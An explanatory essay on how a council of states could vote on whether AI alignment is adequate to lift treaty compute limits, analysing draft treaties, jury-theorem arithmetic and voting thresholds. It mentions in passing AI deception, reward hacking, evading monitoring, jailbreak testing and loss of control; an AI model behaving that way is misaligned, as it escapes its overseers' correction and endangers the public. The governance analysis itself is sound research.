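# Voting by states on whether AI alignment is adequate: honest judgment and national interest

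## What a vote on alignment adequacy would decide

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. An automated training process adjusts a modern system's billions of numerical weights until it performs well, but nobody can yet reliably tell from the weights how the system will act in situations unlike its training. Capability has tended to rise with training computation, so several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would cap that computation until alignment improves. Someone would then have to decide when alignment is good enough to raise the cap, and if a group of states makes that decision, it needs a way to vote.

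No international body had held a vote of this kind by December 2026, and official proposals did not go that far. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. According to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), he thought it too late to ask for a safety pause and argued instead for institutions that can set safeguards and standards. A UN committee did vote on AI that November, by 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. But the dispute was over the UN's role in discussions of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and not over whether anyone could safely build a particular system.

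### Why someone has to judge in advance

A *scale-up* means training or running an AI system beyond the limit that an agreement currently sets. Most drafts express this limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would forbid training above a specified level. Those levels range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

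The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The cap is slightly below the computation used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. A council that voted to raise it might only be readmitting systems of a size that companies had already trained. Under a cap of 10^27, the same vote would concern training runs a thousand times larger.

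Alignment is *adequate* if it is good enough for the particular scale-up being considered, and *inadequate* otherwise. Methods that work for a small scale-up may fail for a large one, so a judgment that alignment is adequate for one scale-up does not carry over to the next. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisages raising the limit gradually in a series of increases, each of which would require its own judgment.

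Training a larger system to see whether it is safe is risky, partly because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before it is trained. For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose limiting computation, although they would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which is more invasive. The more serious problem is that some mistakes would be permanent. Engineers normally learn from failures, but loss of control over AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Some researchers believe that methods that work on systems too weak to take over will also work on systems strong enough to do so, but according to Scher and colleagues, they get only one opportunity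 to test this belief.

That is a pessimistic view, and Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, citing the AI company Anthropic as saying that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. This uncertainty is a reason why a council would have to judge, since it would not need to vote if everyone knew that alignment was easy or hopeless.

The evidence available beforehand is indirect. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests watching whether developers can suppress deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks (inputs that get a system to ignore its safeguards) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by unintended means), and above all whether the remedies keep working as models grow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, for the view that evaluations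 cannot currently certify a system as safe. Testers cannot anticipate every scenario in which a system might do harm, and small changes in a test's wording can shift the results significantly.

So a council would decide under uncertainty. It could allow the scale-up when alignment is inadequate (a *wrongful approval*) or block it when alignment is adequate (a *wrongful refusal*). Careful drafting does not remove the choice between these risks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, makes the same point about thresholds in general, which disrupt safe work if they are set too low and fail to stop dangerous work if they are set too high.

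### Two readings of the same ballot

The vote can be understood as pooling judgments about a fact. Whether alignment is good enough for the scale-up doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and each state has some imperfect evidence about it. On this view, counting votes combines that evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on when a majority of fallible voters is more reliable than a single voter, is relevant here. A state in the minority learns something from the result, since most of the others apparently saw evidence that pointed the other way.

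But the vote could also settle a contest between national interests. Scaling up may favour the state whose companies lead and leave its rivals further behind, while a refusal may give them time. On this reading, the vote has no correct answer and only decides how gains and losses are distributed, which members may or may not be able to accept. A state in the minority would then learn only that it was outnumbered, and would have no new evidence about alignment.

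Finke expects this sort of pressure from both sides. Organisations with money in frontier AI would try to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not doing so served the condition's purpose, and others might spend resources to keep the limits in place even after safe development had become possible.

The two readings lead to different voting rules. If the members are pooling evidence, the rule should depend on how good each voter's evidence is and how much it duplicates the others'. If they are bargaining, it makes sense to give vetoes or extra votes to states that could wreck the agreement by walking out, even if they know little about alignment.

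Some disagreements fit neither description very well. Finke considers a council of experts whose approval would trigger a relaxation of restrictions, and explains why a government might reject the council's verdict in good faith. The government might give more weight to mass unemployment relative to rogue AI than the council does, or it might be more or less cautious. Two governments could agree on every probability, seek no advantage over each other, and still vote differently because one is willing to accept more risk.

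### What the existing drafts provide

Scher and colleagues give authority to an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others. Every proactive decision requires consensus. A separate Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to the training thresholds, but each council member can veto its actions. Other parties to the agreement can recommend amendments, and the council can invite some of them into its deliberations, but they have no vote. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council's decision rule as "unanimous consensus" and says the council may never grow beyond the original two members. *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its own account of how governments could restrain AI on this design.

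Scher and colleagues present consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes it harder to tighten a limit that turns out to be too loose. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A single member can therefore undo an emergency tightening by withholding consent.

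A similar rule applies to smaller training runs. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either can refuse.

Scher and colleagues say fairly little about adequacy itself. In their commentary, they suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions may include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project, but leave the details open to debate. The agreement has no expiry date, and its articles set out a procedure for the council to change thresholds but don't specify what the council would have to believe about alignment before raising them.

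*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a very different design. A coalition of countries would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The model is Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founding members would hold 15% between them, and countries in good standing would share 10%. Later members could buy the remaining 23%, though companies that bought equity would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself, and major decisions would need two thirds.

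The note's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty text in its appendix omits this condition. The United States and all the other founders together hold 67% of the equity, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Without the extra condition, the United States could reach two thirds with the votes of later members and override every other founder. Under either version, no major decision can pass against the United States, because all the other members combined hold 48%.

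We can only infer from the treaty text where adequacy would be judged. The text lists as major decisions when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what constraints to place on the document that describes its intended behaviour, but not whether to start a larger training run. Development would, however, have to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that tie further development to safety measures, and members must adopt that policy by supermajority. Read literally, the text would require two thirds of the votes to set the test of adequacy, but would let the United States alone decide whether a proposed training run had met it.

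That may be unintended, but it is close to the stated idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which is to give other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions while the United States makes the day-to-day ones. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress that it does not plan to pursue, so the gaps are unsurprising.

Both designs base their distribution of votes on power. Scher and colleagues say theirs reflects geopolitical realities, and Forethought gives the United States a majority to make its plan feasible. Neither argues that these voters, with these weights, would be the best judges of whether alignment is adequate. Distributing votes this way may be right for getting an agreement signed, but it suits a bargain, and whether alignment is adequate is at least partly a question of fact.

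Finke treats exit most fully, and assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China. Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which the parties set up a new organisation. The organisation proposes *relaxation conditions*, which trigger an increase in the limit. The parties must agree to these conditions, but the organisation determines whether they have been met, so states would vote only on the criteria.

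Finke wants the states' agreement because some will be more worried about AI than others, and a body acting alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict for some states. If the states cannot all agree, agreement among a designated subset might be enough. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social developments, so alignment would be one part of the test.

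Deadlock has opposite results in the two treaties that limit training. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the existing limit stays in place indefinitely if members cannot agree. Under Finke's, parties that cannot agree on conditions after five years may agree to a two-year extension. Otherwise the agreement ends, so a failure to agree on anything would seem to remove the limit. A state that wants a scale-up therefore has a reason to obstruct under Finke's treaty but to compromise under Scher and colleagues' draft.

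The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend addresses adequacy most directly. National AI safety institutes would have to be convinced that a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation does not pose an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. If they determine that it does, the states would have to pause its development. But the recommendations contain no voting rule, so the proposed treaty does not settle whether development continues when one institute is convinced and another is not.

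For comparison, Hastings-Woodhouse describes a purely American project in which a board of technical experts has legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. At set checkpoints, developers would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The board's members might still disagree or make mistakes, but they would not represent rival states.

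### Nine states and a proposed scale-up

Suppose nine states belong to an agreement and have one vote each. A developer proposes a scale-up. Alignment is either adequate for it or inadequate, and all nine states initially consider the two equally likely.

Each state then obtains some *private evidence*, which is what it knows about adequacy that the others do not. The formal literature calls this a signal. This is realistic because safety institutes may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own jurisdictions, as Scholefield and colleagues note. A state's *competence*, written *p*, is the probability that its private evidence points to the truth. In the example, *p* is 0.7 for every state. If alignment is adequate, a state has a 70% chance of seeing evidence that it is adequate and a 30% chance of seeing misleading evidence, and the same odds apply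 if alignment is inadequate. The example also assumes for now that states err independently, meaning that once the truth is fixed, a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The 0.7 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how well governments judge alignment.

*Approval* is the collective decision to allow the scale-up, and *refusal* is the decision not to allow it. The *required count*, *k*, is the number of yes votes needed for approval among *n* voters. With nine states, a simple majority means *k* = 5 and unanimity means *k* = 9. Scher and colleagues' initial council has *n* = 2 and *k* = 2, while Forethought's weighted votes have no single required count. A vote is *pivotal* if changing it would change the outcome, with all the other votes held fixed. If approval needs five of nine votes, a state's vote is pivotal only when exactly four of the other eight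 states vote yes.

A voter's *standard of proof*, *q*, is the probability of adequacy above which it prefers approval. If the voter judges the harm from a wrongful approval to be *a* and the harm from a wrongful refusal to be *r*, it should prefer approval when the probability of adequacy exceeds *a*/(*a* + *r*). The standard is 0.99 for a government that considers wrongful approval 99 times as bad as wrongful refusal, and 0.5 for one that considers them equally bad. It does not measure how likely adequacy is, and two states with identical evidence can have very different standards.

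Suppose that one of the nine states has private evidence that points to adequacy. A *sincere* vote is a vote for what the state would choose if it were deciding alone on that evidence. An *informative* vote follows the evidence, so that others can learn from it, and in this case it would be a yes. People tend to confuse the two because they are often the same, but they can differ when the standard of proof is high. A government that demands near certainty would vote no if it had only one fallible indication of adequacy, and it would also vote no if that indication were unfavourable. Its vote is sincere, but other states can't learn from it which indication the government saw.

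A *strategic* vote is one chosen for its effect on the outcome, given how the state expects the others to vote. A state may vote strategically for its own advantage or to make the group's decision more accurate. For example, a state that believes the other eight approve too easily might vote no, despite its own favourable evidence, because it thinks the group will then be right more often.

A state casts an *interest vote* when it votes for its national advantage, whatever the evidence on adequacy. The state in the example might vote no because its developers are two years behind and a refusal would help them catch up. If its developers were ahead, it might vote yes, which its evidence also supports. That would still be an interest vote, because the state would have voted yes even if the evidence had pointed the other way.

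## Separating the safety question from the national stakes in it

Suppose the nine states vote on whether a developer may go ahead with a scale-up, and five vote yes. Nobody could tell from the result what the five agreed on, because the vote combines three questions: how likely a serious failure is, how much risk is acceptable, and who gains.

Only the probability of failure is the same for every state. States may estimate it differently, but their estimates concern the same event, and evidence that should change one state's estimate should change the others' too.

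States can agree on that probability and still disagree about whether to accept it. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable because governments impose strict safeguards against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. They also cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Anthropic builds frontier systems anyway. Scher and colleagues would oppose this even if the risk were only 10%, so they and Amodei disagree at least partly about what a risk of that size justifies, and perhaps about whether others would take the risk if Anthropic didn't.

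The gains from a scale-up differ from state to state, and some states may lose from it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which matter for their security. The same scale-up can't improve the relative position of both a leading state and a rival that is behind.

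Asking whether alignment is "adequate" doesn't fully separate the safety question from the national stakes, because "adequate" already implies some tolerable level of risk. An agreement can avoid this by listing the failures that count, such as a system acting against its operators' instructions in a way they cannot stop. Alignment is then adequate if the scale-up would cause none of these failures. A state whose standard of proof is 0.99 will accept up to a 1% chance of a listed failure.

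### When voters answer different questions

In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff called the general difficulty the mixed-motivation problem. If some people vote for what they think is right and others for what benefits them, the total measures neither. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) gives Wolff's example. Option A benefits 40% of voters and option B benefits the other 60%. In both groups, 20% believe A is best for everyone and 80% believe B is. Those who benefit from A all vote for it out of self-interest, while those who benefit from B vote for what they think is the common good. A wins with 52% of the vote, made up of the 40% who benefit from it and a fifth of the other 60%.

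B would have won with 60% if everyone had voted for their own interests, and with 80% if everyone had voted for the common good. A won only because some voters did one and some did the other.

The same thing can happen with nine states and a simple majority. Suppose four would gain from the scale-up and five would lose. One gainer and one loser judge alignment adequate, and the other seven states judge it inadequate. The gainers vote for their own advantage, so all four vote yes. The losers vote on the evidence, so one votes yes and four vote no. The council approves the scale-up by five votes to four, although seven of its members think alignment is inadequate and only four stand to gain. If instead the losers voted for their own advantage and the gainers voted on the evidence, the five losers could block a scale-up that most members thought safe.

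Different standards of proof can produce the same count without any interest votes. If all nine states put the chance of a listed failure at 3%, but five would accept up to 5% and four no more than 1%, the result is again five to four. Someone who read the vote as a poll on alignment would wrongly conclude that the council was almost evenly split on the facts.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* that citizens should vote on what the general will is (roughly, what serves the common good), and that a citizen in the minority has been mistaken about it. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld suggested in 1988 that Condorcet's jury theorem explains this view. If there is a common good, and voters judge it independently and are right more often than not, the majority in a large assembly is very probably right.

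*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) objects that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will, so the majority has nothing independent to be right about. Whether or not this is the best reading of Rousseau, a council on AI can use the distinction between votes that estimate an answer and votes that settle it. A majority can be wrong about the probability of failure, because a vote can't make a system safe. It is much less clear that a majority can be wrong about how much risk the members should accept together, since the vote itself may settle that question.

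A majority vote can also be informative when voters have no common good to find. In Nicholas Miller's *Information, Electorates, and Democracy* (1986), voters have conflicting interests and may misjudge which option serves their own. The correct decision is the one that a fully informed majority would choose, and imperfectly informed voters can still be likely to reach it. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, describes this version of the jury theorem, with conflicting interests, as the politically relevant one. If every state on the council voted for its own advantage, the count would be fairly good evidence of which outcome benefited more states, but not of whether the system would obey its operators.

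### Asking experts something narrower

States could instead leave the factual question to experts. Finke considers asking a council of experts for the probability of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years, and comparing the figures with and without the agreement. (The comparison in Finke's text is the wrong way round. Read literally, the agreement would end if keeping it made catastrophe substantially less likely. This is presumably a slip, but in a treaty it would be a serious one.)

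Governments may have different priorities from the experts and be more or less cautious, so Finke expects them to see a binding verdict as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. These objections mostly concern acceptable risk. They would be weaker if the experts only reported how likely each kind of harm was and left the states to decide what to do about it.

Finke proposes instead that the experts judge whether researchers have solved specific technical problems, modeled on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Researchers might have to prove that a system meets certain safety requirements, identify all the internal features that explain its outputs, or build a system that resists attempts to make it produce harmful content. Finke does not consider any of these sufficient by itself.

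Finke describes a test of resistance to misuse that shows how a narrow condition can go wrong. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a system. They succeeded on many individual test cases, but none of them got harmful output on all ten. In a later public challenge, several people did so within five days. If approval had required only that no tester succeed on all ten, the system would have met the condition until the public challenge. Even a lasting pass would mainly concern misuse by people, and would be weak evidence about a system that pursued its own aims.

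Finke expects that conditions that are easier to verify will generally capture the risk less accurately. For example, states could relax the limit after a period without AI-related incidents. That would be fairly easy to check, but opponents of the scale-up could cause incidents on purpose, and a good record with restricted systems may be weak evidence about more powerful ones. Finke would put accuracy ahead of both sovereignty and verifiability.

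Dividing the question also makes it harder to combine the answers. Judges who vote on each issue in a case can reach a different result than if they had voted on the case as a whole, which Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a scale-up is safe only if people can monitor the system reliably and the system resists misuse. Three of the nine states think both conditions hold, three think only the first does, and three think only the second does. Each condition passes by six votes to three, yet six of the nine states think the scale-up is unsafe. A council that asks narrow questions therefore also needs an overall judgment.

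### The dispute over perplexity

Even a purely technical measure can be disputed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based partly on *perplexity*, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It is the inverse of the geometric average probability that the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. A model that always gave the right continuation a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well.

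Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure on 30 November 2026 and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit or who would check compliance, and that they said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Perplexity measures capability, not alignment. It could help define what counts as a scale-up, but the milestone in monitoring would be closer to a test of whether alignment is adequate.

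Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit, one of which is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

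Developers could also worsen a model's perplexity without making it much less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan still worries that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

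*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their scores on the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models of the period (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress.

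Even the unit of measurement can favour one side. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, this gives them a lower perplexity per token, so a naive common limit would restrict Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that the measure would be easy to adjust. They are probably right, since Ivanov made such an adjustment for the open models. But someone has to notice the bias and argue for correcting it, and the side it benefits has less reason to.

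None of this proves that either company took its position to gain an advantage. Publishing its figures put OpenAI at a real disadvantage, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and Kaplan supports sharing them. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think perplexity limits would be worthwhile despite their gaps if a reasonable third party adjudicated them. They also consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, which is a good argument for narrow measures.

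Training computation, the measure in most draft treaties, can also fail to track progress. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, far less than outsiders had assumed. A cap at that level would have allowed most of those models, including some that advanced the frontier. If states voted on which measure to use, each would have a reason to prefer one that put its own developers far below the limit. They would probably agree more easily before they knew which systems the measure would restrict.

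### A ballot in three parts

A council could use a narrow measure to define the scale-up and then ask about the risk directly. A sample ballot might look like this, with an annex that describes the proposed system, its safeguards and the failures that count:

| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | If the developer carries out this scale-up with the safeguards in the annex, how probable is it that the system will cause at least one listed failure within five years? | A percentage, with supporting evidence |
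| Acceptable risk | What is the highest probability of a listed failure at which your government would accept this scale-up? | A percentage |
| Policy | Considering the risk, the benefits and the effects on your country, should the council allow the scale-up? | Yes or no, with reasons |

States should set their limit on acceptable risk before they see the evidence on the proposal, so that they can't choose a limit that gives the result they want. The five-year period is only an illustration, but the ballot needs to specify some period, because the estimates of states that assumed different periods wouldn't be comparable.

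The agreement also has to specify which answers decide the outcome, since the doctrinal paradox can arise too. Suppose three states estimate the risk at 1%, 2% and 5%, and would accept at most 0.5%, 4% and 4% respectively. The median estimate of 2% is below the median limit of 4%, which suggests approval. But two of the three states estimate a risk above their own limit. Either method could be reasonable, provided the members choose it before they see the answers.

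Better wording can't guarantee honest answers. David Estlund's thesis, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, distinguishes what a vote means in a theory of democracy from how people actually vote, and a ballot's wording can settle only the meaning. In the nine-state example, three of the gainers judge alignment inadequate but want the scale-up anyway. On this ballot they could report a high probability of failure and still vote yes on policy, and the other members would see that they had other reasons for supporting it. They could also report a falsely low probability, but they would have to record a number and give evidence for it, which would be harder to explain away later than a bare yes.

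## Choosing how many votes approval needs when states vote honestly

Suppose that all nine states vote honestly, each following its own evidence, and that they still err independently. We then have to choose how many yes votes approval should need. An old argument supports the obvious candidate, a simple majority of five.

### Why a majority is usually right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority is when an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability *p* and that they err independently. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the reverse happens, and a very large group is almost sure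 to be wrong.

If each state judges correctly with probability *p* = 0.7, a majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three states, 84% in a group of five and 90% in a group of nine. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that with *p* = 0.8, thirteen voters are enough for the majority to be right more than 99% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem also requires voters to vote according to their own evidence, a condition that *Committee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) describes as unstated in Condorcet's analysis.

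The result for very large groups follows from the law of large numbers. The share of correct votes settles close to *p*, so the correct side has a majority if *p* is above one half. Mathematicians already knew that law in 1785, so Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, counts the steady rise in reliability with group size as Condorcet's new contribution.

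Adding two states to the nine shows why reliability rises. The new states can change the outcome only if the nine split five to four and both new states side with the four. They then correct the decision if the four were right and spoil it if the four were wrong. A formula from Grofman and colleagues implies that corrections are *p*/(1 − *p*) times as common as spoiled decisions, or 7/3 times as common here. Adding two equally competent states therefore helps whenever *p* is above one half.

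### Turning the costs of error into a count

A majority that is right 90% of the time approves 10% of the inadequate systems it considers. That is far too many for a government that thinks a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

The vote itself indicates how confident the council can be. The odds of adequacy are the probability that alignment is adequate divided by the probability that it is inadequate. Each yes vote multiplies these odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each no vote divides them by the same number. If the council starts from even odds and gets *k* yes votes out of *n*, the no votes cancel *n* − *k* of the yes votes, which leaves

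odds of adequacy = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*).

The council should approve if the resulting probability exceeds its standard of proof, *q*. Equivalently, it should approve if the odds exceed *a*/*r*, the ratio of the two harms, which is 99 when *q* = 0.99.

The table applies this to the nine states. The last column gives the average harm per proposal if half of all proposals are adequate, a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm, and a wrongful approval does 99.

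| Required count | Probability of adequacy with exactly that many yes votes | Chance of approval if inadequate | Chance of approval if adequate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 9.9% | 90% | 4.94 |
| 6 | 92.7% | 2.5% | 73% | 1.39 |
| 7 | 98.6% | 0.43% | 46% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.04% | 20% | 0.42 |
| 9 | 99.95% | 0.002% | 4% | 0.48 |

Seven yes votes make it just under 99% likely that a system is adequate, so the council needs eight. It would then approve only about 0.04% of inadequate systems, but also only about 20% of adequate ones. A council that never approved anything would do 0.5 units of harm on average. Because the assessors are so fallible and the standard is so strict, requiring eight votes does only about 15% less harm than that. A simple majority does about ten times as much harm as never approving anything.

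The starting odds matter too. If the council initially gives adequacy a probability of 0.2, eight yes votes raise it only to 98.9%. All nine states then have to agree, which they would do for 4% of adequate systems. In general, if *s* is the starting probability of adequacy, the required count is the smallest whole number *k* for which

*k* > *n*/2 + [log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − log(*s*/(1 − *s*))] / [2 log(*p*/(1 − *p*))].

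The second term doesn't depend on *n*, so the council needs the same lead of yes votes over no votes whatever its size. Votes of 8 to 1 and 53 to 46 both have a lead of seven, and would justify the same 99.7% confidence if the 99 states were as competent and independent as the nine. This is why Laslier and Weibull find that the best share of votes to require approaches one half in very large committees, however much worse one error is than the other, provided that voters recognise both states of the world equally well. Few people would trust a vote of 53 to 46 that much, and rightly, because 99 governments would hardly have 99 independent sources of evidence.

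If a treaty requires a fixed fraction of votes, approval will therefore need more evidence as members join. With nine states, a two-thirds vote means a lead of three, which gives a probability of 92.7%, while with 99 states it means a lead of 33. It would be better to specify a lead, or to recalculate the required count whenever the membership changes.

Small councils have the opposite problem, because even a unanimous vote may provide too little evidence of adequacy. Scher and colleagues' two-member council requires consensus, but if each member has a competence of 0.7 and the prior odds are even, two yes votes give a probability of adequacy of only 84%. The two members would also agree to approve 9% of inadequate systems. To meet a standard of 0.99 from the same prior odds, each would have to be right about 91% of the time.

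The members also have to settle on a single *q*. Laslier and Weibull choose the count that minimises the members' total expected harm, which gives extreme views a lot of influence. Suppose eight states consider a wrongful approval 10 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the ninth considers it 10,000 times as bad. The eight alone would want a count of six. Averaging all nine ratios gives about 1,120, which requires unanimity. Using the median ratio would keep the count at six, but the most worried state might refuse to sign up to that rule.

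### Better evidence or a stricter count

Raising the number of votes required from seven to eight cuts wrongful approvals to a tenth, but it also cuts approvals of adequate systems by more than half. A stricter threshold can reduce wrongful approvals only by rejecting more systems that are adequate. To reduce both errors, the council needs more evidence, from either more assessors or better ones.

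With nineteen states of the same competence and a required count of fourteen, the council would approve 0.01% of inadequate systems and 47% of adequate ones. Both figures are better than with nine states and a required count of eight. Raising the competence of the original nine from 0.7 to 0.8 would help more. Meeting the standard of 0.99 would then take only seven votes, and the council would approve 0.03% of inadequate systems and 74% of adequate ones. Average harm would fall from 0.42 at the original competence to 0.15.

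Evidence from medicine suggests that pooling judgments can reduce both errors. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' judgments under three rules. Larger groups detected more true cases and raised fewer false alarms under all three, and they outperformed their best radiologist. The gains levelled off at about nine members. Radiologists make the same kind of judgment many times and can find out whether they were right, so a council on alignment shouldn't expect gains as large.

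More assessors may also mean less time for each. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, model a fixed amount of time that one person can use alone or three people can divide. Competence starts at one half and rises steadily with study. The single assessor does better unless the group's members learn more than twice as fast as someone working alone, and the group does better for every amount of time only if they learn more than three times as fast. States have their own budgets, so adding a state doesn't usually take money from the others. But a developer may offer only a few weeks of access to an unreleased system, and nine short inspections could then be worth less than one long one.

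### What a yes vote means

The calculation so far assumes that states recognise adequate and inadequate systems equally well. Suppose instead that they are hard to convince, and vote yes on 40% of adequate systems and 10% of inadequate ones. Each state is then right only 65% of the time if both cases are equally common. But a yes vote is strong evidence, because it is four times as likely if alignment is adequate. A no vote is weaker evidence, since it is only one and a half times as likely if alignment is inadequate. Five yes votes and four no votes therefore give a 99.5% probability of adequacy, so a simple majority meets a standard of 0.99. This rule would approve 0.09% of inadequate systems and 27% of adequate ones.

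Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a large group can make both false alarms and misses rare. The required share of votes must lie between the rate at which members say yes when they shouldn't and the rate at which they say yes when they should, here 10% and 40%. They mostly study animals, such as a group deciding whether a noise is a predator. When a false alarm is much worse than a miss, each individual raises the alarm only on strong evidence, so the group should act even if only a minority raise it. In one simulation, where a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, a large group does well with a quorum of 3.5%. Under simple majority, it almost never acts and is right only 30% of the time.

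A council risks counting caution twice. If each government votes yes only when it is nearly certain, and the treaty requires eight yes votes out of nine, the council will refuse almost everything. The treaty should either have states vote on which way their evidence points and build caution into the number of yes votes required, or let governments apply their own standards and require fewer yes votes. Having states report probabilities, as in the three-part ballot, would avoid this choice and preserve information that a yes-or-no vote discards.

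### Weighting unequal assessors

States will differ in competence, because some have large institutes that test models and others have none. The best weight for the vote of a state with competence *p* is proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982, and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) explains it with examples. The formula follows from the calculation of odds above, because a yes vote from the state multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A state that is right only half the time gets a weight of zero.

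The council should approve if the total weight of the yes votes exceeds that of the no votes by more than log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). Unequal costs or starting odds change this threshold but not the weights, which depend only on competence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) prove in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that if states recognise adequate and inadequate systems at different rates, a state's weight is the log likelihood ratio of its yes vote minus that of its no vote.

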